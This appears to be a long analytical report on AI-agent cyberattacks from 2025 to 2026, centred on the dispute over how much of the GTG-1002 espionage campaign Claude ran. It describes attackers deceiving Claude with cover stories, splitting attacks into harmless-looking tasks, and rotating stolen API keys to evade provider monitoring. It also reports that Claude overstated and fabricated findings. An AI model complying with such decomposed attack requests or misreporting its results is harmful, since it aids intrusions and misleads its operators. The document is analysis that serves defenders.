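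Anthropic probably goes too far in describing every task as innocent-looking. A security tester might check whether a leaked password works, but has little reason to sort a company's private data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic also gives inconsistent accounts of who divided the attacks into tasks, naming Claude in its full report and the human attackers in its shorter summary. If Claude did, at least one instance must have had much more information about the plan than the instances that checked passwords.

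An automated system at Anthropic eventually flagged GTG-1002. Analysts had found the Vietnam campaign, and apparently GTG-2002, by hand. Anthropic added detection methods after those cases, and one of them may have caught GTG-1002, though the company has not said so.

It is also unclear what triggered the alert. The full report attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack". Graham mentioned classifiers and YARA rules, which search files or text for known patterns, but did not say which kind of system raised the alert. If the volume of activity triggered it, the case shows the value of monitoring customers over time. But if a single request was enough, filters that check individual requests are more useful against this kind of attack than Anthropic's description suggests.

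### Why a state would use a model that its maker could watch

Chinese spies gave an American company the chance to discover them, shut them out and inform the US government by using Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found this odd and told CyberScoop that in the spies' position she would probably have built something in-house. She concluded that they had wanted people to see what they were doing, perhaps as a message to Washington.

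The group's precautions count against her theory. It hid its connections behind a private network, spread its work over many accounts and lied to Claude about its purpose. A group seeking publicity might have taken some of these steps to avoid being stopped too early, but they fit better with a group that wanted to stay hidden.

Graham's simpler explanation was that the hackers probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent. He thought they had to use an American model because export controls had kept Chinese developers from getting enough chips to train an equally capable one. Anthropic supports those controls and used the case to argue for them, so it has an interest in this explanation.

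The part about Claude's abilities is plausible without the argument about chips. A ban does little harm to a state, since it can open new accounts. If the hackers expected a few weeks of access to the best available agent, they may have thought several successful break-ins were worth the risk of discovery.

It would help to know what the group did after the ban. If it moved its program to a Chinese model and got similar results, it did not need Claude, and Saade's question about why the group took the risk would be harder to answer. If its attacks became slower or failed more often, that would support Graham's view.

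### An expected attack that came early

OpenAI, Google and Meta had named automated attacks in their frameworks before the campaign. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) also gave "fully automated cyberattacks" as an example of what its new testing method was designed to anticipate. Anthropic, whose model the group used, was the exception because it had no formal cyber threshold at the time.

None of the published descriptions fits the campaign exactly. Google's 2024 description covered opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, but GTG-1002 chose its targets, which included major technology companies. OpenAI's threshold for automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" came closer, but GTG-1002's operators still had to approve the main steps, and most of the attempted break-ins failed. The threshold also covers systems that remove bottlenecks to large-scale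 attacks in other ways, as a system that lets one operator do the work of ten people arguably does.

Developers were less accurate about timing. The campaign began about 16 months after Google DeepMind judged such dangers to be beyond existing models, and only about five months after OpenAI said much the same of its own. The campaign does not prove OpenAI wrong, because the hackers used another company's model and nobody has shown that they caused harm on the scale OpenAI meant by "severe". The May 2025 forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was fairly accurate, since GTG-1002's operators automated much of their attack but stayed involved.

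After the campaign, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity. It said that level includes models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies. GTG-1002's use of Claude would meet that description even though people approved the main steps. OpenAI has since placed several models at the High level, including GPT-5.6-Sol.

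It is harder to judge whether the campaign crossed any framework's harm threshold, because Anthropic has not published what the group stole or from whom. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths and economic losses, and espionage may cause neither until long after the theft. A chemical company might lose sales years later to a competitor that had its formulas, and a government might never learn which of its decisions a rival could predict.

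## The dispute over how much of the espionage campaign the AI ran

When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025, it estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. Within days, security researchers objected that nobody outside the company could check this, and more than a year later that still seems true. Claude very probably carried out most of the individual steps, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't support a precise percentage, and the company has described what the percentage measures in several ways.

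### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's speed, the volume of requests and patterns in the group's activity. It also saw a large gap between how much data went into Claude and how much text came out. It took this as a sign that Claude was analysing the stolen files itself rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

The peak rate Anthropic first published, thousands of requests per second, was hundreds of times too high. The corrected rate of several per second is still too fast for an operator typing every command, but it doesn't show how often the operator stepped in. Thirty copies of Claude each sending one request every ten seconds would together send three per second, whether the operator intervened every ten minutes or once a day. Anthropic has not published how it calculated from these request patterns that the AI ran 80 to 90% of the campaign.

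Some of the automation also came from the group's own program, which tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Hackers have used conventional software for such jobs for decades.

Anthropic has also changed its description of what Claude did 80 to 90% of. Two of the versions come from Logan Graham's testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security in December 2025.

| Source | What Claude did 80 to 90% of |
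|---|---|
| Anthropic's full report | The tactical work, with people supplying 10 to 20% of "total effort" |
| Anthropic's shorter summary | The campaign |
| Graham's spoken testimony | The work that previously required humans |
| Graham's written testimony | The campaign's tasks |

Claude's share of the tactical work could be very different from its share of the whole campaign, because building the program was part of the campaign but not of the tactical work. Suppose people spent 1,000 hours building the program, and each of 30 attacks then took ten hours of Claude's time and half an hour of an operator's. Claude would account for 95% of the hours spent on the attacks, but only 23% of those spent on the whole campaign.

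### The two timed examples

The times that Anthropic gave for two stages of an attack allow a rough check on its estimate.

| Stage | Claude | Operator | Operator's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and using it to get in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8 to 14% |
| Stealing the contents of a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4 to 14% |

The low end of each range pairs the quickest review with Claude's longest run, for example 2 minutes out of 242, and the high end pairs the slowest review with the shortest run, for example 10 minutes out of 70. If quick reviews went with short runs and slow reviews with long ones, the operator's share was only about 3 to 5%.

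That is well below the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributed to people. Both figures can be right, because the examples leave out other human work, such as choosing targets and keeping the program running. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attacks it timed or whether the two examples were typical. An attack in which Claude reported false results would have taken more of the operator's time.

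### Time, actions and decisions

Even an exact share of time would be a poor measure of who ran the campaign, because it depends on how fast the software works. If Claude spent four hours on a break-in and the operator spent ten minutes, the operator's share would be 4%. If a faster model did the same job in 24 minutes, the operator's share would rise to 29%, even though the operator did the same work.

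Claude's share of the work is larger when measured by number of actions. If Claude issued 2,000 commands in an attack and the operator gave three approvals, the operator performed about 0.15% of the actions. But a simple scanning program can also perform thousands of actions, and nobody would say it ran the attack.

The result changes again if only the most important decisions count. The human operators made most of these, choosing the targets and deciding when to attack, when to use the stolen passwords and what data to keep. But Claude's decisions about which systems to explore and which files looked valuable were important too, because a poor choice could have kept the group from getting the intelligence it wanted. Any percentage would depend on who decided which decisions were important.

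Much of the public argument mixed these measures up. In its summary, Anthropic called the campaign the first large cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". That description is reasonable for the actions but wrong for the main decisions. Anthropic's Jacob Klein was more careful, telling CyberScoop that the campaign was the most autonomous misuse the company had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

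Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and described the campaign as a hybrid in which an AI coordinated the work under human direction. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she said existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but thought the important part was that the AI coordinated them largely on its own. They disagreed more about whether it was significant for an AI to coordinate ordinary steps than about what had happened.

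### Results that Claude made up

The strongest evidence against full autonomy came from Anthropic, which reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Graham testified that it had also reported successes that never happened, so the operators had to spend more time checking its results.

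Some of these errors take much less time to catch than others. A program can test a password in seconds by trying to log in. But if Claude labels a document as valuable intelligence, someone who knows the subject may have to read it. If Claude marks 40 documents as important and each takes three minutes to check, the review takes two hours, compared with the 5 to 20 minutes in Anthropic's example. A group that skips the review may pass worthless material to its superiors.

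Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, suggested that the AI's unreliability might explain why the hackers succeeded so rarely. In Murray (2025), *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, he added that Anthropic's account implied the hackers had got more reliable work out of Claude Code than it typically delivers. This is a fair reason for caution, but attackers can tolerate more failures than a company using the same tool for bookkeeping, because a failed break-in often does them little harm.

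### Missing indicators

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces that other organisations can search for on their own networks, such as the internet addresses of the attackers' machines or digital fingerprints of their files. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no "actionable intelligence" and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist who writes as djnn, who said that threat reports usually name the attackers' tools and give advice on finding them, and that little in Anthropic's report was verifiable.

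The Stack contrasted this with a report from the security company Volexity a month earlier. Volexity had also concluded that a group it linked to China was using language models, though it had no access to the group's chatbot accounts. Its evidence included the pace and variety of the campaigns and some decisions that made no sense. Volexity published indicators.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and other partners. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included rival AI developers. This helped the recipients, but a chemical manufacturer that was not among them still could not check whether it had been a target, and independent researchers had nothing to test.

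Publishing the indicators would have helped confirm that the attacks took place. It would have revealed much less about Claude's share of the work, because a scan looks much the same to the target whether a person or a model ordered it. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for more direct evidence of Claude's role. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, where the model had gone wrong and how often people had to intervene.

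Anthropic could answer most of that by publishing a timeline of a few attacks, without victims' names or technical details, that shows each message from an operator and what Claude did before the next one. It would also show whether the two timed examples were typical.

### Few successes and familiar tools

Critics also pointed out that few of the break-ins had succeeded. Four of the roughly 30 targets, or about 13%, lost sensitive data, according to a copy of an article from The Verge that cites The Wall Street Journal. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a summary of the dispute, argues that this low rate undercuts the claim of a dangerous new ability.

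The success rate alone can't settle that, because nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same targets. The effort each attempt took also matters. One operator who attacks 30 organisations and breaks into 13% of them has four victims, one more than a team that attacks six by hand and breaks into half. A low success rate also doesn't show how autonomous the attack was, since a fully automated attack can fail as easily as a manual one.

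Beaumont also objected that the hackers had invented nothing new, and Anthropic agreed. This matters to defenders, who can use familiar defences against familiar tools. But it doesn't count against the claim about autonomy, which concerns who operated the tools.

The sceptics had a stronger argument about what agents could do. Researchers interviewed by journalists that November had found that agents needed human help to complete long tasks and automated attacks little better than older software. But Michael Coates, the investor who testified beside Graham, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. About 82% of the flaws it reported were real. By the end of 2025, an agent could evidently do much of a skilled tester's work, though it still produced false results like those GTG-1002's operators had to weed out.

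### Motive and attribution

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The security consultant Daniel Card called the disclosure a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, Jones (2025) argued that frightening stories are good publicity for AI companies.

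Anthropic stood to gain from its report, which advised security teams to use AI for defence and mentioned that its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude. But it also had to disclose that spies had used Claude to steal from several organisations, which reflected badly on the product. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta gave away the weights of its main models. Graham's testimony gives little support to LeCun's specific charge. In his opening statement, Graham asked for faster government testing of models, better sharing of threat intelligence and more help for defenders, none of which would ban open models.

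A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to distrust the parts of the account that only Anthropic can verify, such as the percentage of the work done by the AI. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign happened, because the affected organisations, authorities and competing companies that Anthropic told about it could have contradicted a false story.

Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, rejected the accusation on 14 November without addressing the details. He said he was not familiar with the report, criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI, and Graham answered that Claude was simply better.

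As further evidence that China was responsible, Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely aims of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Outsiders cannot verify this or the rest of the evidence for the attribution.

Anthropic could watch Claude work, but it had to infer from indirect signs that the operators worked for China. An error in that inference would not affect its estimate of how much of the campaign Claude ran.

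### Who has confirmed the account

No government, victim or other company seems to have published independent confirmation of Anthropic's account. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) treated the account as fact, citing Anthropic's own report in its letter inviting the company to testify. Graham testified under oath, which gave him a strong reason not to lie. But the members asked him why detection had taken two weeks and what Congress should do, and did not press him on how the company had arrived at its figure of 80 to 90%.

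The House Committee on Homeland Security was also inconsistent about how autonomous the operation was. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) announced the hearing as a response to a "partially autonomous" operation. At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen said the attack had shown that complex campaigns could run with "little to no human interaction". The announcement was closer to what Anthropic had reported.

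MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, now has an entry called *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, which attributes the operation to a group with a "likely China nexus". The entry adds no evidence of its own, because its list of techniques closely follows Anthropic's account and cites the same reference throughout.

### What later evidence changed

In April 2026 Sandra Joyce, vice president of Google Threat Intelligence, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed, but that she expected them "very, very soon" (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Her statement supports sceptics of the most dramatic accounts of the campaign, but it is consistent with Anthropic's earlier description of an operation with about 30 targets and regular human approvals.

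Other parts of Joyce's remarks make Anthropic's account more believable. Google had seen attackers use HexStrike MCP, a tool made for security testers that connects AI models to many hacking functions, much as GTG-1002's program did. It had also caught a China-based group asking Gemini for advice while pretending to take part in a hacking competition, a cover story similar to GTG-1002's.

Anthropic's September 2026 report described the trend more strongly. AI directly executed or coordinated most of the operations it covered, often with people as overseers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, so this finding doesn't describe misuse as a whole. Some attackers have since left agents to work unattended.

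That report also included indicators of compromise, whose absence had been the main complaint the year before. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, found that security experts had largely applauded the report, though Anthropic still gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects.

By late 2026 nobody could reasonably argue that agents were incapable of such an attack. OpenAI had by then placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. But the abilities of a better model in 2026 don't prove what Claude did in September 2025, so the original percentage is as uncertain as when Anthropic published it.

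### Lessons that hold at lower levels of autonomy

Live Science concluded that, for most experts, the importance of the case did not depend on whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work, but the difference is large for a developer estimating uplift. If an operator is limited by his working hours, he can attack twice as many targets when his share of the work falls to half, five times as many when it falls to 20%, and ten times as many when it falls to 10%. Graham's comparison with a ten-person team therefore fits the top of Anthropic's range.

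As Mitrokotsa argued, the gain also depends on what the hackers could have automated without Claude. Suppose ordinary scripts would have done 60% of the work, leaving 40% to people. If Claude cut the human share to between 10 and 20%, each operator could do two to four times as much work. That is still a serious gain for a state with hundreds of hackers, so even if the sceptics are right about the percentage, threat models need to cover experienced attackers who are short of labour.

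The problem of harmless-looking requests doesn't depend on the percentage, because a filter that checks tasks one at a time would face it even if people had done half the tasks. The critics' remarks about familiar tools support the view that developers should not look only for novel techniques.

If the sceptics are right that people were more involved than Anthropic believed, a less autonomous system was enough to help spies break into several important organisations. Developers would still have a reason to require stronger safeguards before attacks are fully automated.

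Anthropic's claim that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks like this one has much weaker support, because GTG-1002 had programmers who could build the system and operators who could tell when Claude was wrong. Supporting the claim would require evidence from attackers who had neither.

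## Lone operators, criminal crews and unattended attacks in 2026

Similar attacks followed the extortion and espionage operations of 2025. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted attacks by an activist, several criminal crews and at least two espionage groups, who all used AI agents for much of the work. Other companies and governments found more such attacks. GTG-1002 had needed capable programmers to build the software that ran its copies of Claude, but by September 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download a public program such as PentAGI to do much of the same job.

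Two months later, Google reported attackers whose software found and exploited flaws without supervision. In most of the other cases, people still chose the victims and turned the stolen data into money. Developers' threat models assumed that a provider can cut off an abuser. That assumption weakened more than their other assumptions in 2026, because attackers increasingly use other people's accounts or run models on their own machines.

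### One activist and 42 targets

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. The activist kept track of 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them.

The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Programmers sometimes accidentally leave their keys in software they publish. The activist built a tool that looked for such keys, checked which ones still worked and switched between them, so the activist's requests were mixed in with the rightful owners' requests.

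One program managed a group of agents. Some studied a target before and after the break-in, some read the target's code, and some checked the findings of other AI models. The activist also used Claude to write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The exploit worked against at least four sites and gave the activist an administrator's account on each.

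The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that parties use to manage their campaigns. In total, the activist stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' applications, some from minors. The activist tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. At a news outlet, the activist planted a script that profiled the browsers of thousands of readers while searching for the editorial staff's accounts.

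The activist then built a search engine to expose people. It combined the new material with tens of millions of rows from other breaches, including national health identifiers and data from justice systems. The activist put it on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

Anthropic could read the requests, so its account of what Claude built is fairly trustworthy. How much the activist depended on Claude is less clear, because Anthropic gives no evidence of what this person could do before. Anthropic still presents the case as proof that AI can give low-level activists abilities close to those of a state's hackers. Someone who thinks of rotating stolen keys to hide among their owners may already have been a good programmer. The same doubt applies to GTG-2002, the extortionist of 2025.

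The activist got into a third of the targets, whereas GTG-1002 stole sensitive data from about 13% of its own. These rates are a poor comparison of skill, because a think tank's website is usually easier to enter than a large technology company's network, and getting inside is easier than stealing something sensitive.

The frameworks' measures would also capture little of this campaign's harm. A person whose political views appear in a public database might lose a job or receive threats, but OpenAI's thresholds are based on deaths, grave injuries and economic losses.

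### Extortionists, spies and students

Several of the criminals in Anthropic's report appear to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Anthropic groups them as GTG-50014. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into an online software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

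An attack through a supplier can reach a harm threshold more easily than separate attacks can, because the customers' losses are added together. GTG-2002's 17 break-ins would have counted as separate incidents under OpenAI's legal framework. But a single break-in at a supplier would reach the framework's $1 billion threshold if 200 of the supplier's customers lost $5 million each.

One affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The affiliates also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they were extorting.

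GTG-20006 is a spying operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that works for the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and focused especially on military drones. It stole one drone company's complete software kit for a vision system.

Most unusually, GTG-20006 had agents check whether antivirus products recognised its malicious programs. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until it went undetected. Normally, once defenders learn to recognise a malicious program, its makers have to spend time and money writing another. Anthropic says that "at least in theory" such attackers can now outpace the defenders.

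This reduces the usefulness of the indicators of compromise that critics of the GTG-1002 report had requested. A file's digital fingerprint helps little if an agent replaces the file the same afternoon, although the attackers' server addresses may last longer.

The third group, GTG-10007, is hard to place in any threat model that separates novices from states. Anthropic describes it as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably in the city of Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

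The group also had agents search around the clock for unknown flaws, including in a major product that companies use to detect intruders. One series of searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group confirmed several of the flaws in the security product in its own laboratory, which is better evidence than an agent's report, since Claude had falsely reported some successes to GTG-1002.

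Anthropic does not report that the Chinese state directed the students. They may have been working for the state, hoping to impress an employer, or both. A developer who asks only whether a model helps "novices" or "state actors" has no obvious category for them.

### Cases found from the attackers' own files

Almost all the evidence for GTG-1002 came from Anthropic. Other companies found the evidence for two cases from early 2026, which makes it much harder to argue that AI developers are inventing or exaggerating the problem.

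The Israeli company Gambit Security reported in February 2026 that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to attack Mexican government bodies for about a month, starting in December 2025. Gambit had found the hacker's conversations with Claude. Claude's early replies included warnings that the requests looked malicious, but it later complied. By Gambit's count, the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including files tied to 195 million taxpayer records.

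The conversations are good evidence of what the hacker asked for and what Claude did, but weaker evidence of the damage. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the taxpayer records can't each belong to a different living person. The country's electoral institute, one of the bodies named, said it had found no unauthorised access.

The same month, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic between a network and the internet, so taking one over gives an attacker a good starting point for reaching the rest of the network. The attackers looked for firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet and tried weak passwords where the owner required no second proof of identity. They did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls.

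Amazon's case is the best evidence so far that AI lets people with limited skill attack on a large scale, because Amazon saw the attackers fail when the AI's help wasn't enough. They had detailed plans written by AI, but when a network was well defended or a plan needed adapting, they usually gave up and moved on to an easier victim. In Anthropic's ransomware case, the company had inferred the seller's lack of skill from the help he asked for.

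AI let these attackers make enough attempts to succeed without a skilled hacker's judgement. If 1 firewall in 1,000 has a weak password and an exposed login page, a person checking 50 a day by hand would find one about every three weeks, while a program checking 15,000 a day would find about 15 a day.

Google's investigators, however, found a case that suggests new techniques. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on the misuse of AI, describes a group of criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular program for managing computer systems. The flaw let someone who already had a password skip the second login check. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, and Google thinks its early discovery may have stopped them.

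Google inferred from the code, with high confidence, that a model wrote the exploit. The code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a severity score that appears to have been made up. These features are reasonable evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence of whether a model or a person found the flaw.

With the activist's WordPress exploit and the students' research, this makes three cases in 2026 in which attackers apparently used AI on flaws that nobody had documented. In 2025, GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 had succeeded with familiar methods, which made Anthropic's earlier concern with new exploits look misplaced. By 2026 it looked incomplete instead. (Anthropic still wrote in September that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. That is defensible if "technique" means a type of attack and not a particular flaw.)

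### Google's report on "exploit_agent"

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) reports the first known use of AI to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop".

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the attackers' system, which Google's researchers call "exploit_agent". It links several agents, some using leading commercial models and others using models that run on the attackers' own machines. The system continually compares versions of widely used programs from before and after a security fix to find the flaw that was repaired. It then writes an exploit for that flaw and runs it against organisations that have not yet installed the fix.

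People have written exploits by hand for years, but programs can now do it faster and without supervision. If an organisation takes a week to install a fix, it is exposed for two days when a skilled person needs five days to write an exploit, and for almost the whole week when a program needs six hours.

Google's investigators could directly examine the system's code, several scripts for use after a break-in and data about victims. The victim data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The claim that the attackers speak Russian is an inference from comments in the code, and Google did not name a group or a state.

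Google's wording is also narrower than some of the coverage. Otto's article opens by describing an attack run "end-to-end" by AI, with no person involved at any stage. Google's phrase covers finding and exploiting flaws, but not who chose French websites or what happened to the stolen data. Someone still had to build the system, and its configuration file included instructions for the user on where to enter API keys. The headline of Riley (2026), *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, is closer to the finding.

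Even on the narrow reading, the system went further than GTG-1002, whose operators approved every move from studying a target to attacking it, because Exploit_agent had no such approval. If the attacks worked often enough to matter, it would meet the first half of Google's own 2024 threshold, which described fully automated attacks on poorly defended organisations.

It is uncertain how often these attacks worked. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed two flaws, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. An attacker can tolerate that failure rate if each attempt costs almost nothing, but it makes the number of automated attempts a poor measure of damage.

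### The first Swiss cases

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks involving AI agents. Its notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, states that the attackers worked "with the assistance of" an agent, but does not claim that they left it unattended.

The agency said the attackers used programs that can look for weaknesses, choose tools, judge the results and plan the next step independently. Security testers use the same programs. The agency named two examples, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, but The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) points out that the notice did not identify either as the tool used in these cases. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

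The Swiss count has changed twice:

| Date | Attacks reported | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | No number published | All known cases |
| 26 November | 5, of which 3 were on critical infrastructure | 4, of which 2 were on critical infrastructure |
| 2 December | 10 institutions in four sectors | 3 |

The number of successes fell from four to three while the number of attacks doubled. The agency may have since decided that one of the early cases was not a real breach or did not involve an agent, but neither it nor the press has explained the change. For this reason, and because organisations are more likely to notice and report successful attacks, the higher success rates should not be taken as a measure of how good the agents are.

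Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) lists the ten targets as six cantonal authorities, two financial companies, an IT service provider and an educational institution. The attackers breached one cantonal authority, the IT service provider and the educational institution, but neither financial company.

The University of Lugano disclosed that attackers had taken data on about 8,000 users in mid-November. Its operations director, Alan Valnegri, said that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and used a flaw in a program for making online forms. He based this on the logs, which showed the attacker opening all the files at the same time. That is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script can also open thousands of files at once. Logs showing the attacker meeting an unexpected obstacle and finding a sensible way around it within seconds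 would be stronger evidence of an agent.

Italy's national response team described attacks of that kind in the same week. According to The Hacker News, the team had observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours, adapting in seconds and working in parallel without human input. The team did not publish how it had established that the agents worked without human input. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, mostly through old weaknesses such as missing passwords and badly configured systems.

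Florian Schütz, who heads the Swiss agency, said an agent "cannot get into a system" without a flaw (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). So his agency now advises companies to install critical fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours.

### Thirteen minutes at an internet provider

Microsoft was the most careful of the three about what it could prove. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 1 December 2026) describes a break-in at an unnamed internet provider. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the attackers were reading subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. They placed programs for controlling three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes. When the servers could not connect to the outside, the attackers built another route through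 the network in a few more minutes.

Microsoft linked the attack to AI because the provider's servers had been communicating with a machine that hosted the control panel for CyberStrikeAI. The attackers' behaviour was also consistent with AI use. They worked on several tasks at once, and after each failure they changed one thing, such as an account name or a setting, and tried again.

But Microsoft also stated that this does not show "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The case therefore does not belong among attacks known to have run unattended, despite its speed. Microsoft saw similar habits in seven other break-ins, including ones at a national rail operator, a government body and two universities. Microsoft could not tie them to one operator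 or campaign, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026).

An earlier Microsoft report, *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), describes attackers who used ARTEX to find companies' login secrets in public code, after which agents "operating on behalf of" the attackers acted inside the companies' systems. The report shows that agents did the work, but it too leaves unclear how closely someone was watching.

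Only a model's provider sees the operator's messages, so Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's approvals, but Microsoft could not say who did what here. If attackers move to models on their own machines, nobody else will see those messages unless the police seize the machines or the attackers leave their files exposed. Claims about autonomy may then become harder to check as they become more important.

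### Stolen keys, resellers and local models

Stolen keys bypass the identity checks OpenAI had suggested for keeping banned users out, because the account belongs to a real customer who has already passed those checks.

Stolen keys also make misuse harder to detect. Suppose the activist had 20 stolen keys and needed 5,000 requests a day, or 250 per key if spread evenly. If each owner normally sent 5,000, the owner's traffic would rise by only 5%, which looks like an ordinary busy day. If the provider does notice, banning the account would cut off an innocent company, so it has to tell the owner to cancel the key. The attacker then moves to the next one.

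The ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys from the organisations they broke into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic lists three advantages of stealing keys: the attacker can sell them, gets computing power at somebody else's expense, and leaves a trail that leads to the keys' owner. The computing power matters to an extortionist because running many agents for weeks can be expensive, and the victim pays for it on top of its other losses.

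Criminals have started targeting AI companies for this reason. A Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, used to steal from hotel-booking and financial platforms, and in one case tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of data. It then tricked an AI company's automated testing system into exposing its keys to several providers' models. Within about four days, it tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies. It most wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but it never got one.

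Other attackers buy access from resellers. Google's May report describes services that open accounts automatically, use up the free trials and hide who the customer is. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that the price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Rising prices usually mean that demand has grown faster than supply, but they could also mean that providers have become better at shutting down stolen accounts, making those that still work more valuable.

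Some attackers rent AI services and computing power in a victim's name. In another case from Google, an attacker used one leaked access token to set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account, then requested more processors. ITPro describes a criminal who had also taken over an organisation's cloud systems. He used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. A provider that takes two weeks to spot a pattern would detect such an attack too late to stop it.

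Some sellers of AI access also cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it said was discounted access to Claude, but gave buyers a different model and stole their login details while they used it. In February 2026 Google described a criminal service called Xanthorox, whose sellers advertised their own independent model but secretly used commercial ones.

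Providers can still ban attackers, though more slowly and with less certainty than before. As long as a service like Xanthorox depends on a commercial model, the model's provider can cut off all the service's customers at once if it can identify the service's account. Anthropic also found the activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates despite the stolen keys.

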